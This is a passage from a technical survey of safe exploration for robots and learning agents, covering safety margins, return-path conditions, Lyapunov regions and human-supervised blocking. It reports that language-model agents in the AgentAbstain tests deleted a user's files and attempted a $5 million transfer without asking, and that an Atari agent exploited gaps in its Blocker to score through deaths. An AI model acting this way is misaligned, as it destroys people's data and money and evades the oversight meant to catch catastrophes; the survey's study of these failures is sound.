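| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is how far the final choice rose above the threshold, as a share of what the best possible choice would have achieved.

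When the norm bound was too low, the failure rate averaged 0.859 percent across the 100 functions, within the 1 percent that the user asked for, but it was above 13 percent for the worst function. The worst case matters because a user has one robot with one safety function, and the theorem is supposed to hold whatever that function is. A user with the worst function would have had no way of knowing it beforehand.

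With the correct norm, almost a third of the runs in the table never began to explore, which helps explain why the shortcuts are so common. Lowering β until the robot starts moving is risky, however, because SafeOpt is meant for cases where a single failure is unacceptable, so there is no tuning phase in which to discover that β is too low.

Even a correct norm doesn't guarantee safety if the kernel is wrong. In a further test, the Gaussian process was set to treat scores as correlated over four times the true distance. Violations occurred again, with 943 of 10,000 runs unsafe on one function.

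### Safety from L alone

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* fixes this by removing the Gaussian process from the safety test. Its algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), certifies new behavior with the plain margin rule, y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. LoSBO still uses the process to predict which trusted behavior is worth trying next. If the predictions are bad, the robot wastes trials, but it doesn't try anything unsafe. Users can therefore set β to 2 or any other value, and change it halfway through if exploration is slow.

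In the same experiments, LoSBO had no unsafe runs. Only 0.018 percent of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.9 percent, the best of the group. It did better than SafeOpt with the correct norm because it could safely use an overoptimistic β.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The experimenters calculated L from the function itself, on a fine grid, and added 10 percent, which nobody tuning a real robot could do. SafeOpt also had no failures when it was given the right numbers. The case for LoSBO is that an engineer is more likely to know L than the norm. L is a rate of change in ordinary units, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. For example, a robot that brakes at a constant 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. If its top speed is 5 metres per second,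 the stopping distance can't grow by more than 1 metre for each extra metre per second, so L = 1 is valid for the distance left in front of an obstacle.

That calculation covers only the effects the engineer thought of, and wet leaves would change the braking rate. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that the Lipschitz-only method has been used to tune the steering control of cars, but says that finding an upper bound on L in practice "is not trivial".

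The limit E is an assumption as well. Many sensors have errors that follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit. If the standard deviation is 0.05 and the operators set E = 0.1, about 2.3 percent of readings will be too high by more than E. In 20 trials there is a 37 percent chance of at least one such reading, which could certify something unsafe. The guarantee becomes probabilistic again, and the operators have to work out the probability themselves.

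LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of getting close to the best reachable behavior. The proof relies on the Gaussian process and the safety test working together, and LoSBO separates them. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* suggests that LoSBO may fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, though none appeared in the experiments.

A second version removes the need for a grid, which grows quickly as settings are added. With 100 values per setting, three settings give a million combinations and ten give 10²⁰. The margin rule builds the region from balls around past trials, so the algorithm can search inside each ball directly. This version keeps the safety guarantee and has been run on test functions with up to ten settings.

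### Why trials cannot safely reveal L

The agent can estimate L as it explores by taking the steepest rate of change in the score between any two behaviors it has measured. This estimate is only a lower bound on L, and the margin rule requires an upper bound. The function may be steeper somewhere the agent hasn't been. To rule that out, the agent would have to go there, which it isn't allowed to do until it knows that doing so is safe.

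Suppose the brackets of the robot's roof rack begin to bend at 2 kilograms. The stability score falls by 0.2 per kilogram up to that point and by 2 per kilogram after it, so it reaches zero at 2.1 kilograms. Readings of 0.6 with an empty rack and 0.4 with 1 kilogram give an estimate of L = 0.2. The margin rule then certifies a load of 2.5 kilograms as safe, though its true score is −0.8. The robot could have safely detected the steeper slope only by testing loads between 2 and 2.1 kilograms, and it had no reason to test that range.

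Sharp changes are also more likely near danger than elsewhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose error is multiplied by a factor a at every step. With a = 0.9999, the error slowly dies out, and after 100,000 steps it is less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. With a = 1.0001, it grows without limit, and after the same number of steps it is about 22,000 times its original size. An agent that had tried only smaller values of a would not have seen such a sharp change.

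Tokmak and colleagues object that L is usually unknown too, and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm. They are right when L has to be estimated from data. But L can sometimes be obtained from another source, as in the braking example. Without such a source, L has little advantage over the norm.

### Estimating smoothness from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues propose estimating the norm during the run. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far to within the noise, and computes the norm of each one. It discards a calculated number of the largest norms and uses the largest that remains as its bound. As readings accumulate, the random functions can differ less from the real one, and the bound tightens. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small areas around past trials, so a steep region far away doesn't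 slow it down where the function is gentle.

The estimated norm was too low for only two of 200 functions with known norms. In six simulated control tasks, the algorithm improved performance every time without breaking the limit. SafeOpt often failed when given a low guess at the norm, for instance by crashing a lunar lander, and usually explored very little or stopped early when given a high one. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm ran 30 trials safely.

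The theorem behind this is weaker than SafeOpt's because it assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody knows the distribution real functions come from, so the user is in effect supplying a prior belief. If the real function is unusual, like the rack with the bending brackets, the estimate may be too low and the theorem gives no protection. The experiments' settings also allowed for quite a lot of failure. With 99 percent confidence, the guaranteed probability of a safe run was 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent.

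*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) uses neither L nor the norm. The user specifies a way of generating random functions, which may include sudden jumps. The algorithm generates many functions that agree with the readings and takes their lowest and highest values at each input as its bounds. It certifies an input only if every generated function is above the threshold there. The number of functions needed grows with the number of candidate inputs. With 100 candidates, one performance function and one safety function, a 10 percent chance of error requires more than 4,000 functions. Generating them takes computer time rather than robot time, so the method is practical for small problems. It tuned a real Furuta pendulum without any violations.

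Being able to include jumps is useful because no finite L describes a function that jumps, but the generator has to produce the right kind of jumps. The user now has to describe the whole range of functions that the real one might be, instead of choosing a number for smoothness.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* applies a similar idea to the noise. SafeOpt's proofs don't cover sensors that occasionally produce wild readings, as radar and laser scanners do, and they usually assume the same noise level everywhere. This method simulates the noise many times and uses the largest simulated error as its bound, so it can handle both wild readings and varying noise levels. But it needs a realistic noise model and still assumes that the user knows the norm.

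### A cheaper method that keeps L

Other researchers accept that L has to be known and try to reduce the computation. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, estimates the score at x from the readings taken within a distance λ of it, and the error of this estimate is at most

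L·λ + a noise term that shrinks as nearby readings accumulate.

The first part of the error bound accounts for readings that come from slightly different behaviors, whose scores can differ from f(x) by up to L·λ. In the roof-rack example, if L = 0.2, λ = 0.5, the noise has size 0.05, there are 100 candidate loads, δ = 0.01, and every reading in range counts equally, the total error bound is about 0.41 with one reading in range and about 0.13 with 100. More readings can't bring it below 0.1. A smaller λ would lower that limit, but fewer readings would then fall within range.

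The rest of the algorithm follows SafeOpt, with the same expanders and possible maximizers. Baumann and colleagues prove a similar guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the final choice is near the best in the reachable set. The guarantee requires a safe starting point and known values for L and the noise level, but not for the norm.

Baumann and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a simulated seven-jointed robot arm over 410 trials. By the end, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose its next trial on an ordinary laptop, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe's region grew faster at first but stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt's region kept growing and ended up larger because CoLSafe uses more conservative bounds. On the real arm, CoLSafe had no failures and improved the controller faster than SafeOpt did. The researchers recommend SafeOpt when there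 are few settings and finding the best one matters, and CoLSafe for small onboard computers or larger problems.

How fast CoLSafe's region grows depends on λ and on how the average weights nearby readings, so the speed comparison may not hold for other tasks. The safety guarantee depends on L, which was set to 1.75 for the arm. Estimating L from data is left to future work. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) considers an agent that must be in a safe state at every step as it moves between states, and it also assumes that L is known.

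## Keeping a way back when actions have lasting effects

SafeOpt's proof assumes that no trial changes the conditions under which the next one begins. That is reasonable when someone tests controller settings from the same position each time, but not when a robot moves around, because each action determines where the next one starts. Suppose the campus robot rolls down a ramp into a sunken courtyard. The floor is flat, with a stability score of 16 against a threshold of 10, so the robot is safe there. But if the ramp is too steep to climb back up, the robot will never make another delivery or learn anything more about the rest of the campus.

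People learning a physical skill avoid such traps without much thought. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers, who stay out of valleys with no lift, and novice model helicopter pilots, who at first fly low enough that they could cut the power and still land safely.

### Three tests for a new state

An agent that moves through the world therefore needs more than the margin rule. Turchetta and colleagues let a new state into the trusted region only if it passes three tests:

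1. It is safe. By the margin rule, readings from trusted states show that its score is high enough.
2. The agent can reach it with one action from a trusted state.
3. The agent can return from it. Some sequence of actions leads back to the trusted region, and every state along the way passes the first test.

For example, a robot moves over six cells of ground, with A, B and C in the top row of the map and D, E and F in the bottom row. It can move between cells that share a side. It can drop off any ledge here without harm but can climb only one level at a time. It knows all the heights and currently trusts A and B, which are both at height 3.

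| Cell | Height | Lowest score the evidence allows | Safe (at least 10) | Reachable | Can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 13 | Yes | Yes, from B | Yes, to B |
| D | 1 | 14 | Yes | Yes, from A | No |
| E | 2 | 8 | No | Yes, from B | Yes, to B |
| F | 4 | 12 | Yes | No | Yes, through C |

Cell D has the best score of the four but stays out of the region, because the robot would face a two-level climb from D to A, and the only other way out runs through E, which may be unsafe. Only C joins. Suppose readings from C then raise E's lowest possible score to 11. E now joins. Although nothing about D itself has changed, it joins too, because the robot can climb from D to E and then to B. F stays out because it is two levels above both of its neighbors.

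### Policies that preserve the return

Moldovan and Abbeel applied the return condition to policies rather than states. A policy meets a safety level of, say, 0.98 if an agent recalled at a random moment could follow some return policy that would bring it home with a probability of at least 0.98. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the world.

They considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each. One labeled individual states or actions as safe. Suppose each crossing of a wet footbridge carries a 1 percent chance of getting stuck permanently. A policy that crosses twice gets the robot home about 98 percent of the time, but one that crosses a hundred times does so only about 37 percent of the time, so the bridge is neither safe nor unsafe on its own.

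The definition requires a single return policy that works across the worlds the agent thinks possible. Another option was to require only that a way back exist in each of those worlds, but the agent might not know which way to take. For example, a robot behind a one-way door may know that one of two corridors leads home and the other to a stairwell, without knowing which is which.

The last approach was to plan with the average of the possible worlds. If a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability, then on average it opens half the time. An agent that plans with this average expects to get through after a few pushes, but it has a 50 percent chance of never getting through.

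The correct definition is hard to compute because deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced it with a stricter condition that uses the average world but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. Their algorithm first finds the best way home from each state, then the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the condition. Any policy that passes meets the safety level, but the algorithm also rejects some policies that meet it. In one small test, it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

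They ran the algorithm on a simulated 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, with a rover that could descend 45-degree slopes but climb only 5-degree ones. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain fell after 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Exploration impossible |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

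The rover with no return requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average world also got stuck. Up to a point, a return requirement makes exploration faster as well as safer. But relaxing the requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 gained nearly five times as much information, and requiring certainty of return stopped the rover from exploring at all.

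### Combining return with measured safety

Turchetta and colleagues combined the return condition with SafeOpt's safety margins in an algorithm called SafeMDP. They assume that the agent knows exactly where each action will take it. A state then either has a way back or doesn't, so the footbridge problem doesn't arise and the algorithm can test states one by one.

The return test also takes little computation under this assumption. The algorithm starts with the trusted region, adds every certified state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. It then picks the most uncertain expander and sends the robot there by the shortest trusted path. Such a path always exists if the robot could get from any state in S0 to any other without leaving S0. An S0 with only one state meets this condition if the robot can stay put there.

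The safety guarantee is the same as SafeOpt's. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also certified everything that it could certify by repeatedly applying the three tests if it knew the scores to within ε. The theorem requires SafeOpt's assumptions, plus predictable moves and a connected S0.

The experiment used real elevation data for a 120-by-70-metre piece of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the threshold at 25. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds and stayed out of the crater. Without the return test, the rover never attempted a steep slope but soon got stuck. With the return test but no safety test, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted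 an unsafe move. A version that used both tests and ignored expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area.

These comparisons show that neither test can replace the other. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, since the researchers set β = 2 as a shortcut and had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and reasonable progress. More recently, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* tested a method based on local averages on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain. The method certified nearly three times as many safe states as the baseline, explored in 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73, and had no violations, compared with one for the baseline.

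A certified way back can also disappear if safety changes over time. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* that the safe area may then shrink until the agent has no safe action left.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of recovery

A drone can't wait in one cell while it plans its next move, and its states vary continuously. Control engineers therefore look for a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which a given controller always brings the system back to a goal state while keeping it inside the set. For a self-driving car, the goal state might be driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane.

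The standard tool for finding such a region is a *Lyapunov function*, v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the controller's next step lowers v from every non-goal state with v(x) ≤ c, the system can never leave this set, because v would have to rise above c. Instead, v keeps falling until the system reaches the goal, like a marble losing height in a bowl. The engineer only has to check one step from each state instead of following every possible path to its end. In mechanical systems, total energy is often a good choice for v.

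That check requires knowing the next state. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) showed how to do the check when the dynamics, the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action, are only partly known. The agent has a rough model and learns its errors with a Gaussian process, which gives a range for each next state. The check passes only if v decreases even in the worst case in that range.

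In a simple example, the state is a single number x, the goal is 0 and v(x) = x². At x = 2, the model predicts that the controller will bring the state to 1.6, give or take 0.3. The worst case is 1.9, where v is 3.61, below the current 4, so this state passes. At x = 3, the prediction is 2.7, give or take 0.5. The worst case is 3.2, where v is 10.24, above the current 9, so this state fails. If measurements inside the region cut the uncertainty at x = 3 to 0.2, the worst case becomes 2.9, where v is 8.41, and the state passes. If all states closer to the goal on both sides of zero also pass, the region grows from v ≤ 4 to v ≤ 9. In practice, the algorithm checks a grid of states and uses Lipschitz constants to calculate a margin for the gaps between them.

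To collect the measurements, the agent has to try actions other than the controller's. These actions can increase v as long as they leave the system inside the region in the worst case, since the controller can recover from anywhere in it. At x = 1, for example, the agent may try an action that could push the state out as far as 2. The agent chooses the permitted trial with the most uncertain result, updates the model, and then looks for a controller with a larger region.

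Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system never leaves the true region of attraction. An idealized version of the algorithm also finds the largest region that the chosen v allows, up to a small error. The proofs assume the following:

- The dynamics are not random, and their Lipschitz constants are known.
- The norm of the model's errors has a known bound.
- Someone has supplied a suitable v.
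- The first controller works near the goal.
- For the result about the largest region, the agent can reach any state in the region that it wants to measure.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum balancing upright. Its motor was too weak to stop it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. The initial model underestimated the mass and left out friction, so the first controller could recover only from small tilts. After 50 measurements, the estimated region was considerably larger and still lay inside the true one, which the researchers could compute because it was a simulation. The pendulum never fell. However, this experiment also used the shortcut β = 2, and the grid becomes too large to check when the state has many dimensions.

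### ActSafe: whole policies, with resets

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that the Lyapunov method needs a simulator to supply its data, so it can't learn from ordinary experience. ActSafe's algorithm learns a model of the dynamics from complete runs and certifies whole policies. As in SOOPER, each policy has a cost budget. The algorithm calculates a policy's expected cost under every version of the dynamics that fits the data and certifies the policy only if the highest of these costs is within budget.

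In the first phase, ActSafe ignores the task reward and runs the trusted policy that visits the states where its model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, the worst-case costs fall, so more policies come within budget. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe switches to the trusted policy with the highest reward.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy is within budget and the final policy is near the best in the reachable set. The theorem assumes a safe initial set of policies, a known cost function, Gaussian disturbances, Lipschitz dynamics and a known norm bound. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length makes the bound at least 64 times larger.

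ActSafe has no return test because each episode ends with a reset. A policy that drives the campus robot into the sunken courtyard could therefore pass if someone resets the robot by carrying it out every evening.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe had no safety violations in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model instead of the worst case was unsafe. ActSafe's caution somewhat reduced its final reward. As and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on robots that navigate by camera. It broke the safety limits much less often than rival methods, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count. They consider this realistic, since an agent might gather its first data under supervision. But the supervisor is then responsible for safety when the agent knows least.

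### Keeping a return path without using it

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets. Its algorithm, SageDynX, starts in a small set of states where a known controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely. Every plan must obey all constraints and end back in this set under every plausible version of the dynamics, so the vehicle always has a certified way back. The vehicle follows a plan until it has gathered useful information about the dynamics, then makes a new plan from wherever it is. If it finds no informative plan, it finishes the old one and returns to the safe set. The researchers say this rarely happens in practice.

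An agent that doesn't know its own dynamics can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. SageDynX picks a plan that would reach an informative state under at least one plausible version of the dynamics. If the agent gets there, it takes its measurement, and if it ends up somewhere else, it learns that this version was wrong.

To make this precise, suppose the model's error and the random disturbance together shift each step by at most e, and that the dynamics magnify an existing deviation by at most a factor L per step. After k steps, the vehicle can be off its planned path by at most

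e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

A deviation above the limit proves that the model was less accurate somewhere along the path than assumed. With e = 0.01 and ten steps, the limit is 0.1 if L = 1 but about 10 if L = 2. Long plans in unstable systems therefore require an extremely accurate model.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, the vehicle always obeys its constraints and the agent has a nearly optimal policy after a finite time. "Optimal" here means earning the most reward over a fixed planning horizon, among policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous series of safe policies. The assumptions include a known norm bound, bounded disturbances, known constraints, and the ability to steer between any two states in the safe set. The agent therefore knows its constraints but has to learn how the vehicle responds, whereas the SafeMDP rover knew how it moved but had to learn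 which ground was safe.

In simulation, a drone followed a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a car followed a racing line within the edges of its track. SageDynX had roughly a tenth of the regret of the two methods it was compared with, one that never learned and one that explored first and optimized afterwards. On the car task, it computed each control sequence in about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst possible disturbance at every step may be too cautious.

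### When the same action has different outcomes

On ice or loose sand, a robot can slip into a cell it wasn't aiming for. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* handles this case for an agent that knows the probability of each outcome but not which states are safe. Its return test starts with the certified states from which some action might lead toward the trusted region and can't leave the certified set. It then removes any state from which a slip could land the robot somewhere with no such action, and repeats until there are no more states to remove. From the remaining states, the robot will get back with probability 1, although the number of steps is unpredictable.

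The reachability test also becomes stricter, because every possible outcome of an action must be acceptable, including unintended ones. In the six-cell example, if the robot might slide into E when it aims for C, it could not make that move until E was certified, even though C passes all three original tests.

In 80 trials on eight simulated maps, the robot moved as intended only 35 percent of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The new method reached the goal in every trial without a violation. A method that assumed predictable moves reached the goal in 35 percent of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65 percent.

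The version for continuous states drops the return test because sets of states are too hard to track. The robot should still stay safe at each moment, but it may get stuck. In 425 runs, it reached the goal 70 percent of the time and broke the safety limit 7 percent of the time, while the competing method reached the goal 42 percent of the time and broke the limit 50 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. Another variant lowers β whenever the robot gets stuck, which raised successes to 88 percent and violations to 10 percent.

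The last version moves a robot arm across a table of containers with unknown weights, some of which it has to push aside without tipping them too far. It also drops the return guarantee, since the safe area can shrink as objects move. In 55 simulated trials, the arm reached the far side 76 percent of the time with no violations under the more cautious of two settings, and 82 percent of the time with violations in 4 percent under the less cautious one. A real arm with a spatula also got past Pringles cans weighted with rocks in two layouts, while a controller that simply headed for the goal knocked cans over.

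### What the return test forbids

The arm couldn't have done its job under a strict return test, because it had no way to put a can back exactly where it was. Many other useful acts can't be reversed either. Nobody can unsend a message the recipient has read, and a company can't count on getting back a product it has shipped.

Whether the test blocks such an act depends on what the designers include in the state. If the state is only the campus robot's position, the robot can leave a parcel at the wrong door, drive home and pass, so the test misses lasting harm. If the state also includes the parcel's location, the test forbids every delivery, even a correct one, because the robot can't take a parcel back after handing it over.

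It is better to require separate approval for each kind of irreversible act, and keep the return test for everything else, than to lower the required probability of return. The test measures only how likely an act is to block the return, regardless of what the act achieves, so a threshold low enough to permit a delivery might also permit a drive into the lake. With separate approval, an agent could write and revise a message freely, since it can delete a draft, and would need permission only to send it.

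## Asking a person before an unfamiliar step

An agent that asks permission to send a message learns from a refusal that sending it would be a mistake, without making the mistake. Similarly, an operator who knows that a plank across a trench is rotten can stop the campus robot from attempting a crossing that might destroy it.

But people usually answer without giving a number, so the agent can't apply the margin rule. An agent told to "go round by the bridge" can't tell how dangerous the plank was, or whether the same advice applies to the next plank. It needs another way to decide which other situations an answer covers.

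### Approving, showing and blocking

People can guide an agent's actions in three main ways.

| Form | What the person does | What the agent learns | Who has to notice the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Accepts or rejects an action the agent proposes | Whether that action is acceptable | The agent, which has to ask |
| Showing | Demonstrates what they would do here | One acceptable action | The agent, which has to ask |
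| Blocking | Stops an action and usually substitutes another | That the action was unacceptable | The person, who has to watch |

A rejection leaves the agent with nothing to do until it makes another proposal or uses its fallback. A demonstration gives the agent an action immediately, but it conveys less about danger than a rejection does. If the person steers left at a fork, the agent doesn't know whether the right-hand path was dangerous or just slower. With blocking, the agent treats silence as approval, even when the person has looked away.

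*UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several ways robotics researchers have combined these forms. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner's own actions have led to. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on novelty and risk. RLIF treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, so the correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal.

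Approval and demonstration are only useful if the agent asks for them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes language-model agents that acted without asking. In one test, the instructions escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and destroyed the archive it had just made. In another test, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

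### Blocking in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, an early experiment, William Saunders and three co-authors avoided this problem by slowing down Atari games so that a person could inspect each action before it took effect. If an action would have been catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the rest of the agent's training at full speed.

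The researchers had to choose which outcomes would count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on the first level. The person could prevent each of these at the last moment, so they needed no skill at the game. Blocking would be harder to use against an error whose consequences appear hundreds of frames later.

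Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out catastrophes.

The researchers also tried penalizing agents for catastrophes without blocking them, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that has behaved well for a long time may therefore still need the Blocker.

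The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get, so the agent could score more through deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, an agent with an early version of the Blocker learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate of 0.005 per frame. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001. Wrong labels had therefore caused much of the failure, although the corrected version still let some deaths through.

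The cost in human time is

time per decision × decisions per catastrophic attempt × catastrophic attempts needed for training.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. It rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. An agent that careful from the start would have needed about 110 days of supervision to produce the same 120 examples. So the safer the agent already is, the longer a person must supervise it to train a Blocker. *Trial without Error* estimates at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, if walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe.

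One remedy the researchers suggest is to let the person rest while the agent is somewhere familiar and call them back when it nears somewhere new. This requires a rule that calls them back for every new danger. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to robots that can get into states they can't leave on their own, such as when an arm pushes an object off its table. The paper's algorithm learns to detect such states, so the robot requests help only when it needs it.

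### The chance of never having a catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues formalize the question of how rarely an agent can ask for help and still be safe. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's *payoff* is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

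The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs,

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Small risks compound here as they did on the wet footbridge, so even a payoff of 0.99999 at every step leaves only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million steps.

Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The usual aim is only for average regret to go to zero, which would still let risk accumulate. If the agent takes an extra risk of 1/√T at every step, its average regret shrinks as runs get longer, but the risks add up to √T, or 1,000 over a million steps. Total regret can go to zero only because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from the first step if the run will be long.

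The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. For the same reason, the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that perhaps an application should not go ahead if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

### Carrying an answer over to a similar situation

To ask less than constantly, the agent has to reuse answers. *Local generalization* is the assumption that lets it do so. If s is the current situation, s′ an earlier one and π(s) the mentor's action in s, it requires that

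|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two situations. Both terms on the left are payoffs in the current situation. The first is for what the mentor would do now, and the second is for what the mentor did before. The old advice may therefore be worse than fresh advice by at most L times the distance.

Local generalization differs from the smoothness assumption behind the margin rule, which limits how fast safety itself can change. Suppose one stretch of path is dry and the next is icy, so every action is much riskier on the ice. If the mentor would brake on both, the left side is zero and local generalization holds despite the jump in danger. It fails only where the mentor's choice changes abruptly and the old choice would be much more dangerous.

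Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3-millimetre spot, ignoring a 3.1-millimetre one is probably safe too. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description of the two cases would have to place them far apart. The agent only needs to be able to measure how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. It doesn't need to know L or have the whole description. Detecting unfamiliarity this reliably is still unsolved in practice.

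Some assumption like this is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't do that while asking the mentor only rarely.

### Why an agent can't ask rarely in general

Local generalization alone is not enough either. The first paper's main negative result is that, in general, an agent that asks questions on a share of steps that shrinks to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

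The proof uses a world in which each answer is useful only in a tiny area. The situation is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random at each step, and the only actions are left and right. The range is divided into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is also safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises steadily toward the middle, as fast as the local generalization assumption allows. Both actions are equally safe at every edge, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating that assumption. Because each section has its own coin toss, an answer about one section gives no information about its neighbors.

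Suppose L = 1, the world has 20,000 sections, and the agent may ask 10,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks about at least half of the sections, and about 500,000 steps fall in those. It can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly about 250,000 times. The risk of catastrophe from a wrong choice peaks at 1/40,000 in the middle of a section and averages 1/80,000. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 3.1, so the agent's chance of having none is e^(−3.1), or roughly 4 percent, compared with 100 percent for the mentor.

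The same calculation works for other question budgets. If the world has twice as many sections as the agent has questions, the agent's chance of survival is at most about e^(−r/32), where r is the number of steps per question. This bound is the 4 percent above at one question per 100 steps, and about 3 in 100 trillion at one per 1,000. The chance of survival goes to zero as questions become rarer.

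The argument works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. If there are too few, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, each wrong choice does so little harm that the agent could choose wrongly every time and still have a reasonable chance of success. The published proof uses an intermediate number, the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps.

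The theorem describes the worst case, and a real mentor is unlikely to toss a coin for every thousandth of a corridor. But it shows that a good mentor and a sensible notion of similarity can't guarantee safety if the mentor's behavior may be arbitrarily complicated.

### A mentor whose policy can be learned

The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that isn't too rich. Learning theorists measure richness by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation matches some policy in the class.

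For example, suppose the mentor drives on if the slope is below some limit and turns back otherwise, and the agent doesn't know the limit. Whatever the limit is, the mentor never drives on at the steeper of two slopes and turns back at the gentler one. The class of possible policies can't produce every combination of choices for two slopes, so its VC dimension is 1. In the world of coin tosses, the mentor may follow any pattern of lefts and rights, so the VC dimension is at least the number of sections, which grows without limit as runs get longer.

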